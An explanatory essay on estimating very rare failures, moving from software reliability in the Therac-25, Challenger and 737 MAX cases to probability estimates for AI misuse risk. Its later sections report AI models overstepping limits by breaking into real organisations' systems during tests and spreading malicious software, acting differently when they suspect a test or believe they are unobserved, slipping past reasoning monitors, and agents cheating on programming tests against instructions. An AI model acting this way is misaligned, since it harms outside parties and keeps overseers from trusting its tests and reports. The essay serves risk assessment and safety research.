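Running more copies at once shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need about 1,500 years to reach 4.6 billion hours. A shorter test can pass a program that fails far too often. If ten copies run day and night for a year, a program that fails on average once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures, still has a 42% chance of passing.

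By this measure, the clean records in the three episodes were weak evidence of safety. Even if nothing had gone wrong in AECL's 2,700 hours of use, they could show only that the Therac-25 software failed less than about once in 900 hours. The 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger were consistent with a risk of up to 12% per flight. The 737 MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours before the Lion Air crash, enough to support a limit of about one failure in 170,000 hours.

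Even these bounds hold only if the test resembles actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that when people speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. They knew of no way to convert a measurement from one environment to another. At Tyler, the Therac-25 failed when an operator corrected the treatment mode within eight seconds. Testers who always took longer than that could have run the machine indefinitely without triggering the fault.

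Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person with no earlier knowledge of a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On one standard way of representing ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a million. Someone who starts with a strong belief in the program can get a much better figure, but that figure comes almost entirely from the belief. In their example, an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and will test for only 1,000, must more or less believe the program has that chance before the test starts.

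The same arithmetic applies to newer technology. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine-learning components in cars, says that demonstrating low failure rates by mileage alone is infeasible.

### Ways around the limit

Engineers fix the mistakes that testing reveals, so the program improves as the test goes on. Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate this improvement using data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 98% per input after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was good enough for flight control, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

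Testing finds the frequent faults first, so further testing improves reliability less and less. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cited a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Worse, correcting a fault can introduce a new one, and there is no limit to how serious the new one might be.

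Writing several versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs can make failure much rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If the versions fail independently, the group fails in about 1 hour in 100 million. Without independence, the probability of failure in a given hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence for fairly unreliable programs, but they can't confirm it for very reliable ones. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, researchers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of testing.

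A good development method is weaker evidence that a program is reliable than the method's users tend to think. If a method has produced n very reliable programs in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. After ten successes, the next program still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

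Mathematical proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but the people who write the specification can get it wrong. A proof that MCAS met its requirements would not have helped the pilots, because the requirements had it act on data from one sensor.

The one exception is systems that act rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that for a system with one input a day, testing could reach their target in 1.3 years if each input took a tenth of a second to test. An emergency shutdown system for a reactor is closer to this case than a flight control computer, which handles ten or more inputs every second.

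### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Very small estimates usually come from an argument, such as a fault tree, and the argument may be unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, three researchers at the University of Oxford, separated the two kinds of doubt. Let X be the accident and A the event that the analysis is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

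An analyst's report supplies only P(X given A). Suppose that figure is 10⁻¹¹, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is unsound. Suppose also that if it is unsound, the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻¹¹ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The result is 100,000 times the reported figure of 10⁻¹¹, and 99.999% of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Better data on the parts could lower the reported figure to 10⁻¹⁵ with almost no effect on the result. The chance of a wrong analysis would stop dominating the result only if the probability of an accident were below 10⁻⁸ even when the analysis is wrong.

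A 1 in 1,000 chance that a risk assessment is flawed looks low compared with the error rates Ord and colleagues found in other fields. One statistical model suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Neither figure measures errors in engineering risk assessments.

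The other unknown, the chance of the accident if the analysis is wrong, is much harder to estimate, and the whole result depends on it. One of the paper's examples shows the problem. Physicists had estimated the chance that a particle accelerator would create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two other researchers found a gap in the reasoning. When they repaired it, they put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, which supported the original conclusion even though the argument for it had been flawed.

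Ord and colleagues agreed that extra uncertainty can generally lower a probability as easily as raise it, but they argued that it would raise an estimate that is already almost zero, because nearly any other value would be higher. They didn't think this doubt makes analysis hopeless, because physicists can add a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, which reduces the chance that both are wrong. Hospitals can protect against a bad program in much the same way, with a separate device that stops the beam whatever the computer does.

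AECL's 1983 fault tree deliberately excluded programming errors, so 1 in 1,000 would have been far too low an estimate of the chance that the analysis was wrong. The second term of the formula made up nearly all of the risk.

### Finding flaws without estimating them

Leveson proposes that engineers stop assigning likelihoods to design flaws and spend the effort on finding and removing them. Her 2019 paper *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* calls likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy". Failure records describe past systems, she argues, and engineers usually build a new system because they want it to be different. Even when the design stays the same, people change how they use it.

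Leveson's examples come from projects on which her group compared its own analysis with the official one. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware was duplicated and the software was rigorously developed. But duplicate hardware does not protect against a design error, and rigorous programming does not correct a mistaken requirement. According to Leveson, almost all accidents involving software come from mistaken or missing requirements, so the official assessment relied on precautions that did not address the most likely causes.

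Her group used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which assigns no probabilities. Thomas, who worked on the method at MIT, wrote that it was meant to catch causes that fault trees overlook, including flawed requirements and harmful interactions between parts that all work. An analysis goes roughly like this:

1. The engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
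2. They map who or what controls each process, and what information each controller receives.
3. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, omit it, mistime it or continue it for too long.
4. They look for reasons why a controller might do that, including reasons that involve no broken part.
5. They turn each reason into a requirement for the design.

One possible unsafe action on the Black Hawk was the crew failing to switch on a backup generator when a main generator had stopped and the rotor blades needed de-icing. The official assessment covered a physical fault in the backup generator. STPA also covered cases in which the generator worked but the crew did not use it, which led the analysts to examine the design of the cockpit warnings.

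Where a project needs to rank hazards, Leveson would use the strength of the available controls instead of likelihood. In her simplest version, the best control eliminates the cause by design, the next best reduces it by design, and the next detects the problem and limits the harm. Training and procedures come last. On that scale, the FAA's directive to 737 MAX pilots after the Lion Air crash was the weakest kind of control. AECL's later interlocks would have ranked much higher, without anyone having to guess how often the software failed.

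She also argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that operators act on their understanding of the system, which depends on the information it gives them. Engineers tend to treat a human error like the failure of a part, as a departure from a set procedure. A single failure rate for crews, like the FAA's 1 in 100, hides the effect of that information, which designers could improve.

The evidence for STPA is weaker than the argument for it. Leveson describes her comparisons as anecdotal, and her own group made them. In her most striking case, a naval vessel entered service on the basis of the official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months, but she says only that the accident sounds like a scenario STPA had identified. She also acknowledges that no method can guarantee a complete list of scenarios.

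Ranking controls also doesn't settle some decisions. Louis Ullian had to decide whether the shuttle was dangerous enough to need explosive charges, and the FAA had to decide whether airlines could fly the 737 MAX for several months before the new software arrived. Knowing that pilot training is a weak control would have given the FAA good reason to worry, but not a way to determine how many weeks of flying were too many.

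### The case for numbers that others can check

George Apostolakis, an MIT professor who advised the US nuclear regulator, defended quantification by arguing that engineers rely on probabilities even when they don't state them. An engineer who adds a backup pump, for example, has judged the first pump likely enough to fail to justify a second. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), he argued that decisions improve when analysts write down such judgements and independent experts review them.

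His best evidence is that the exercise has changed experts' minds. Before the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, nuclear engineers thought core damage was extremely improbable and would always be catastrophic. The study found it much more probable and often less harmful, and it identified a route by which radioactive material could bypass the containment building. At a chemical weapons incinerator in Tooele, Utah, analysts found that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock. The plant was still under construction, so engineers could add a vent.

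A traditional review of the shuttle orbiter's auxiliary power units produced 313 failure scenarios and put 106 of them on the critical list. A later quantitative study attributed 99% of the risk to 20 scenarios, two of which the critical list had missed. NASA's managers could not have given equal attention to thousands of critical items, so they needed a ranking like this. The exact probabilities matter less for ranking, provided the analysts have the order about right.

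Apostolakis defended the method against critics who cite the 1 in 100,000 figure to reject it entirely. He doubted that the studies behind such figures had received serious review, and he pointed to an early quantitative study that put the risk between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 per flight. He also insisted that responsible agencies never base decisions on the number alone. They use it alongside older safeguards such as redundancy and testing, an approach he called "risk-informed" as opposed to "risk-based".

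Yet he conceded much of Leveson's case on design flaws. He listed software failures and design errors among the things that risk assessments handled poorly or not at all, and he praised analysts for not rushing to give software a failure rate "based on dubious assumptions". The remaining dispute is whether a total with such a gap does more good than harm. That depends on whether its readers know about the gap. AECL's analysts knew about it, because they wrote the assumption down. A hospital physicist who received a letter about "five orders of magnitude" had no way to know what the calculation left out.

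The FAA's crash forecast shows the value of explicit numbers even though it failed. The analysts had written down their assumption that 1 crew in 100 would fail, so critics could later identify the mistake and calculate what a different value would have implied. Boeing's hazard rating contained a more optimistic assumption about crews that was much harder to see. But an explicit assumption helps only if somebody challenges it in time, and the FAA had no documented process for independent review.

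Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, and his co-authors objected that defences like this one rely on review to separate good risk assessments from bad ones, which they called a "black art". The wide disagreement between teams in the Ispra benchmark exercises gives some support to their objection.

### Modest claims from evidence

Reliability theorists such as Bev Littlewood think that software should have numerical requirements wherever engineers treat other risks numerically, but that nobody should claim more than the evidence supports. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, agreed in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that quantification would often be impractical.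 He warned, however, that an organisation that merely follows a standard could miss chances to reduce risk where quantification is possible.

British nuclear guidelines applied this idea. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the guidelines ruled out assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. About 46,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that limit with 99% confidence, which is a large but feasible programme. If a plant needs more protection, its designers have to add a separate safety system. The software can then be fairly ordinary, because the plant's safety does not depend on it alone.

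An assessor may have good reasons to trust a simple program before any tests are run. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor use those reasons without exaggerating them. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a full distribution of belief over every possible failure rate. Few people hold beliefs that detailed, so they invent some of the details, which can strongly affect the result. The conservative version requires only the few statements the assessor can defend, then uses the least favourable distribution that agrees with them.

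*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much an assessor's prior beliefs affect the amount of testing needed. In one example, the assessor wants to be about 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible needs 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who specifies only how much probability that same distribution gives to each of three broad ranges needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to about 9,200 demands for the first assessor and 52,000 to 63,000 for the second. For some choices of ranges, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

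An assessor may also believe that a simple program has no flaws. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% sure has none. If the tests are independent, 46,000 tests without a failure would raise the assessor's confidence that the system meets the 1 in 10,000 limit from 70% to at least 99.6%. This lower bound assumes the worst case, in which a flawed program fails only slightly more often than the limit allows.

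This approach comes closest to giving an unknown design flaw a probability. The assessor estimates the chance that a flaw exists, and uses tests to put an upper limit on how often it could cause trouble if it does. Because a program with no flaws will never fail from one, an assessor who is 90% sure that a program is perfect can also say there is at least a 90% chance that it will run for the life of a fleet without such a failure. But the assessor needs evidence for the 90%, and the figure would be hard to defend for a program as complicated as most flight software. If the program does have a flaw, the first accident could also happen in the first month.

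Calculations described as "conservative" can still be too optimistic, and recent work has mostly exposed new ways this can happen. The calculations normally assume that test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that this assumption can eventually give the most optimistic answer compatible with the assessor's beliefs. Once the assessor allows for some dependence, a very long run of successes can even reduce confidence, possibly because an unbroken run may mean the tests are too much alike.

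The quality of the failure records also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car's plan. The monitor can brake for no reason or miss a real danger. If the log records only that it made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, an assessor cannot tell which kind they were. Salako and Muhammad found that apparently cautious ways of handling this missing information can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

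Applied to the three episodes, the modest approach works well for rejecting bad numbers. No feasible test could have supported 10⁻¹¹ for the Therac-25. The rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour that AECL adopted in 1988 was at least testable, since eleven machines running 2,000 hours a year would have needed about two years without a failure. The shuttle's 24 flights could not have ruled out even the working engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The approach would have been less useful for the 737 MAX, because the fleet's record before the first crash was equally consistent with a serious flaw and with none, and Boeing had to choose a severity class before there was any record.

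### How aviation certifies software

Nobody can test airliner software to the required level, so regulators do not ask for a software failure probability. Manufacturers instead follow an industry standard, DO-178, which assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect an error in it could have. Higher levels require more planning, review and testing. In the current version, DO-178C, the levels correspond to the severity classes and differ partly in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

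| Worst effect of an error | Level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | Every condition that can by itself change a decision in the code |
| Hazardous | B | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | Every statement |
| Minor | D | The requirements only |
| None | E | Nothing under this standard |

The committee behind the standard had looked for a numerical alternative, but reported in 1985 that no existing method could estimate the probability of software errors reliably enough for certification. Littlewood and Strigini, who quote the passage, found this honest but unsatisfactory, because a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ should include failures caused by the design, and evidence of good practice falls far short of showing that an aircraft meets it. Regulators knew about this gap. *Design for Validation*, a paper on designing systems so that engineers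 can check their reliability, quotes a senior British official as admitting that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified.

Leveson is harsher and says that such levels have no scientific basis, because rigorous development does not make the requirements right. But her observation that nearly all software accidents come from bad requirements can also count in the levels' favour. It may mean that programmers make few dangerous coding errors, and the levels may be part of the reason. MCAS is consistent with both views, since it failed by carrying out a bad requirement. Any mistake in the severity class also carries over to the level. A function that Boeing rated major would call for level C, however much harm it could do to the aircraft.

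The sociologist John Downer, in *Rational Accidents* (2024), extends the criticism to the rest of the aircraft. He argues that tests and calculations cannot establish failure rates as low as regulators claim, because someone always has to judge how well a test represents reality. For example, engine makers fire dead birds into running engines, and experts disagree about the number, weight and speed of the birds. Modern airliners are nevertheless extremely reliable. Downer credits this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly, airlines flying them for many millions of hours, and investigators learning from each accident. In his view, confidence in airliners comes mostly from that experience, but the formal calculations make it look like the result of measurement.

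If he is right, the danger is greatest when engineers change a design but keep the confidence they had in earlier versions. That describes two of the episodes well. AECL trusted the record of its older machines after leaving their interlocks out of the new one, and Boeing trusted the record of its earlier aircraft after MCAS had bypassed the control column's cut-off. The shuttle is different because it had almost no track record.

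Downer does not tell regulators how large a design change has to be before the old record no longer applies. Littlewood and Strigini had already met this problem in software, where engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A one-line change can matter more than a complete rewrite, so how much of an old record applies to a new design is still a matter of judgement.

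## Probability estimates for AI risk and the evidence behind them

Judging how much of an older design's record applies to a new one is especially hard in artificial intelligence (AI), because developers replace their most capable systems every few months. Regulators still expect developers to assess the risk of severe harm, and a few research groups now express that risk as a probability or an expected loss.

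Most of this work concerns general-purpose systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Someone can misuse such a system even when it works as intended, for example to attack a company's computers. The system can also do something harmful that neither its developer nor its user wanted, which is closer to the design flaws in the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX. The most detailed published numbers are for misuse.

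### What regulators ask for and developers report

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes how to meet them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the code calls for both risk modelling, which traces how an AI model could lead to harm, and risk estimation. The code asks for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and specialists do not agree on what they are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the code offers high-level examples of risk estimates, but that developers lack specific guidance on presenting estimates usefully while conveying their uncertainty. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and produce estimates that cannot be compared with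 each other.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is more specific about harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers to assess the risk that their models contribute to events that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Their description gives no figure for the probability of such events. Aviation rules specify both severity and probability, allowing a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

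Developers' safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. If tests show that a model can do a particular dangerous task, the company adds specified safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. A model's ability to write malicious code does not determine how many criminals will use it, whom they will attack or how much damage they will do.

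Developers mostly define these thresholds in words. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which describes the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. A risk rating such as "low" has the same weakness. Without a scale, one reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 100 a year and another 1 in a million. Aviation regulators also use a verbal rating, "major", but they have attached a probability limit to it. Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but they are hard to disprove from later events.

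### A ransomware estimate from start to finish

The fullest attempt to replace such words with numbers is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It presents nine risk models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that conduct espionage. One model covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, lock their files and demand a ransom.

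The team first estimated the damage without help from AI:

expected yearly loss = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

| Input | Best guess | Range from 5th to 95th percentile | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | An assumed 700 criminal affiliates, narrowed down by size, target and method |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | A compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
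| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Given only for each step | Nine steps, with best guesses from 50% to 90% |
| Loss per success | $815,000 | Ransom $50,000 to $400,000; recovery $0.3 million to $1.5 million | Mostly surveys and reports by security companies |

With the loss rounded to $0.8 million, the result is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Each input combines several estimates. To get the number of groups, the team assumed that about 200 of the 700 affiliates were groups of roughly ten people, that 40% of these groups attacked companies of this size, and that 40% of those both stole and locked data. The team then multiplied by the share of break-ins that exploit a software vulnerability, about 29%, which left ten groups. Sources disagreed widely on how many criminals both steal and lock data, so the team took the figure that was easiest to use.

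For the chance of success, the team used the rule for conditional probabilities. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × ...

Multiplying the estimates is valid even if the steps depend on one another, provided that each estimate is conditional on the steps before it. But the team had little data on individual steps. For the least certain step, it combined scattered facts about companies' defences into a best guess of 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%.

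The researchers checked whether the result was plausible. Their inputs imply that each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If all the roughly 3,000 people they thought worked in this business earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million. Another organisation estimated that actual ransom payments in 2024 were $813 million, which is reassuringly close.

The model does less well when checked against court cases and criminal groups' records, from which Murray and colleagues inferred three or four successful attacks per person per year, or about 35 for a group of ten. Their model implies only 13 (200 × 0.064). With 35, the yearly loss would be about $285 million, nearly three times their estimate. But the same scaling would put worldwide ransom payments at about $1.7 billion, twice the reported total. The two checks point in opposite directions, so the baseline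 may be right to within a factor of about three. That would be good for a number based mostly on judgement, though neither check tests the individual inputs.

### Adding AI to the estimate

The researchers next estimated how each input changes when criminals have AI. They tied their estimates to two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each input, they asked experts what its value would be if criminals could use an AI system able to complete a given task and all the easier ones.

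The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set. The ransomware scenario required about 50 such judgements from each expert, so they assessed only that one. For the published results on all nine scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts. One human expert looked through the model's answers for implausible values.

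A computer then drew a value for each input from one simulated expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many thousands of times. For ransomware with the AI systems of October 2025, the results ran from $8.8 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, a 200-fold range. The most likely value was about $103 million. It is not comparable with the nearly identical figure without AI, because that figure is a product of best guesses and this one is the peak of a simulated distribution. With an AI system that could complete every task on both benchmarks, the most likely value rose to $196 million.

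The simulated experts' probability estimates were fairly close to the human experts', within 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of criminals, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower, and in some comparisons the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times larger. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to use language models to estimate the risk from language models, since the estimator may share the blind spots of the system it is assessing.

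The expected loss rose with AI in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts said that unreliable AI tools could slow skilled attackers down, but part of the fall came from the method. Some baseline inputs had a long tail of very high values, which raised the average. The simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges, so the average dropped even where they expected AI to make little difference.

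Other simplifications affect all nine models. The researchers assumed that criminals could get around any safeguards in the AI systems, and they did not model how defenders would respond, for instance by using AI themselves. Both choices probably raise the estimates, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack lowers them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers were also more than a year old by December 2026, which is a long time in this field.

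### Bands, networks and running estimates

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that point estimates are appropriate where there is no failure history. An analyst can split a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but a language model has no comparable parts. The paper therefore asks assessors to choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, each covering about a factor of ten or more, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The results go into a risk report card.

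Murray and colleagues quote the formula at the centre of the method:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Bands represent uncertainty more accurately, but multiplying them quickly widens the range. If an assessor can place each of the three probabilities only between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, their product is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That could be enough to rank a risk against a much larger one, but not to show that it is below a limit of 1 in 10,000.

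Another approach uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which factors influence which others. These can include defences as well as attacks, and analysts can update them as evidence arrives. They also need many inputs. A two-state factor that depends on ten other two-state factors needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard network cannot represent a loop, such as attackers and defenders each adapting to the other.

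*CENTRY* (2026) proposes estimating risk continually from how an AI system behaves in use. It defines risk as expected harm over a period, weighting each possible outcome by its probability and severity, and gives each component of the risk a budget. Continual estimation suits a system that changes often, but it is probably weaker at detecting failures that need an unusual trigger, because the system's behaviour may look normal until then.

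There may not yet be enough evidence to put any number on some risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing misuse limits on expected harm and applies this approach to several companies' thresholds. For biological weapons, it concludes that there is too little evidence to set a quantitative limit.

### Tests that reached the real internet

All these methods need someone to list the ways harm could occur. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described a pathway that the company's tests had missed. During security tests, its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in a fuller assessment in September.

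The tests gave the AI model a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to find. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

A fault tree for this accident would join two events with an AND gate, the accidental connection and the model going beyond its fictional target. The first is an ordinary human error. Anthropic wrote that it had never tested for the second when there were mixed signs of whether the surroundings were real and the exercise could not be solved as set. Its pre-release checks had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for this situation but thinks other gaps probably remain.

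Like Anthropic's partner, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run a misconfigured test. The institute says an accidental set-up error made a security test impossible to solve. The AI model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test system, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute reported a separate incident in August 2026, but it is not an example of this pathway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in that case.

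One could calculate very different failure rates from Anthropic's incidents:

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs in the first three incidents, among test records where Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet | 6 in 141,000, or 1 in 23,500 |
| Runs in all four incidents, among all the records in a later and much wider search | 7 in 481 million, or 1 in 69 million |
| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 when Anthropic re-created the situation | About 80% |

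The figures differ so much because the misbehaviour depends on a rare situation. The first two mostly reflect how rarely that situation arose in the records, and the third reflects what Mythos 5 does once it arises. To forecast harm from an AI system in public use, an analyst would need to know how often users will create such situations, and they cannot learn that from test records.

The counts may also be too low. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, so the fourth incident was discovered later. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating by AI models as lower bounds because the detection software can miss some cheating.

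### Behaviour in a test and in use

Boeing measured how pilots responded to MCAS in a simulator without the alarms that a real sensor failure would set off. Tests of AI models can go wrong in a similar way, because a model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

Anthropic ran newer models through its re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Each time, the two newer models had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped in a real system, so 30% may be too high an estimate for real use.

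While attacking real systems, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that incident with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5's behaviour did not noticeably change until the evidence was unmistakable, at which point it stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A failure rate measured for one of these models would therefore have been a poor guide to the other, even in the same test.

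When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop listed AI models' awareness of being tested as one weakness of benchmark data.

A test can establish less when an AI model's output often mentions that it may be a test. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and the output mentions this possibility in 960 of them. Only the other 40 could show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. If none of the 40 shows misbehaviour, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 7.5% on the rate of misbehaviour, but this bound means little if the model detected the test without mentioning it.

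The direction of the error is also uncertain. Tests will underestimate the rate of harmful behavior if an AI model behaves better when it detects a test, and overestimate it if the model takes a harmful action because it treats the action as harmless in a simulation. Analysts therefore cannot correct the error by multiplying every measured rate by a safety factor.

### Shared flaws and shared instructions

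Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, so having three copies check the same work may add little protection. Their answers contain some randomness, so they may not all make the same mistakes, but an analyst should not assume that their errors are independent.

The Mythos 5 incident shows how one flaw can also weaken a safeguard. Anthropic had developed automatic monitors that read an AI model's written reasoning after the event and check it for sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. However, newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

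AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also fail together because they share instructions. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments in which agents solved programming problems and one of the tests that checked their code was faulty. An agent could act honestly by reporting the fault or by submitting correct code and failing the test, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

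Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Vaid then ran another experiment and found that a single sentence explained the gap. Only the teams had been told that a solution would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. An estimate of 7% would have understated the rate by a factor of six for agents given that sentence, which a user might easily include.

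From the second round on, agents could open a file that listed the code each teammate had submitted and showed which code had passed the tests. If one agent cheated successfully, the others could copy it. As a rough illustration, if one agent in a team of four cheats 7% of the time and each of the other three copies it half the time, all four will cheat about 1 time in 114. If each of the four instead cheated independently 7% of the time, all four would cheat about 1 time in 42,000.

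Dependence between inputs is also a problem for estimates of misuse. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that becomes better at one step of an attack is likely to become better at the others. Ten inputs have 45 pairs that could be related, and analysts seldom have the data to estimate even a few of those relationships.

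Assuming independence may change an average only slightly while leaving out nearly all of the extreme risk, as the ransomware model can illustrate. Suppose a new AI system might halve the chance of failure at each of the nine steps. Improving all of them would raise the overall chance of success from 6.4% to about 29%. If there is a 1 in 2 chance that all the steps improve together and otherwise none do, the average chance of success is 18%. If each step has a separate 1 in 2 chance of improving, the average is 14%, but the chance of the worst case, in which all nine improve, falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 512.

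Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating every step for a given level of AI ability and by taking all the inputs in each simulated run from the same expert. If an expert is pessimistic about everything, the runs that use their estimates combine all of those pessimistic values.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

In some ways, AI systems are easier to study than aircraft or rockets. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger accident, whereas an AI developer can run millions of tests and keep a full record of each. Anthropic could rewind the Mythos 5 incident to a chosen moment, alter the evidence and run it again, which no accident investigator can do with a flight crew. A developer can also change an AI model or add a monitor fairly quickly, while the 737 MAX was grounded for about 20 months.

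Large numbers of tests can support much stronger claims than the shuttle's record could. If 3 million independent and realistic tests produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 in a million. But people may use a popular system a billion times, and a rate of 1 in a million would then mean 1,000 failures. Realistic tests are also hard to arrange when users can ask for almost anything.

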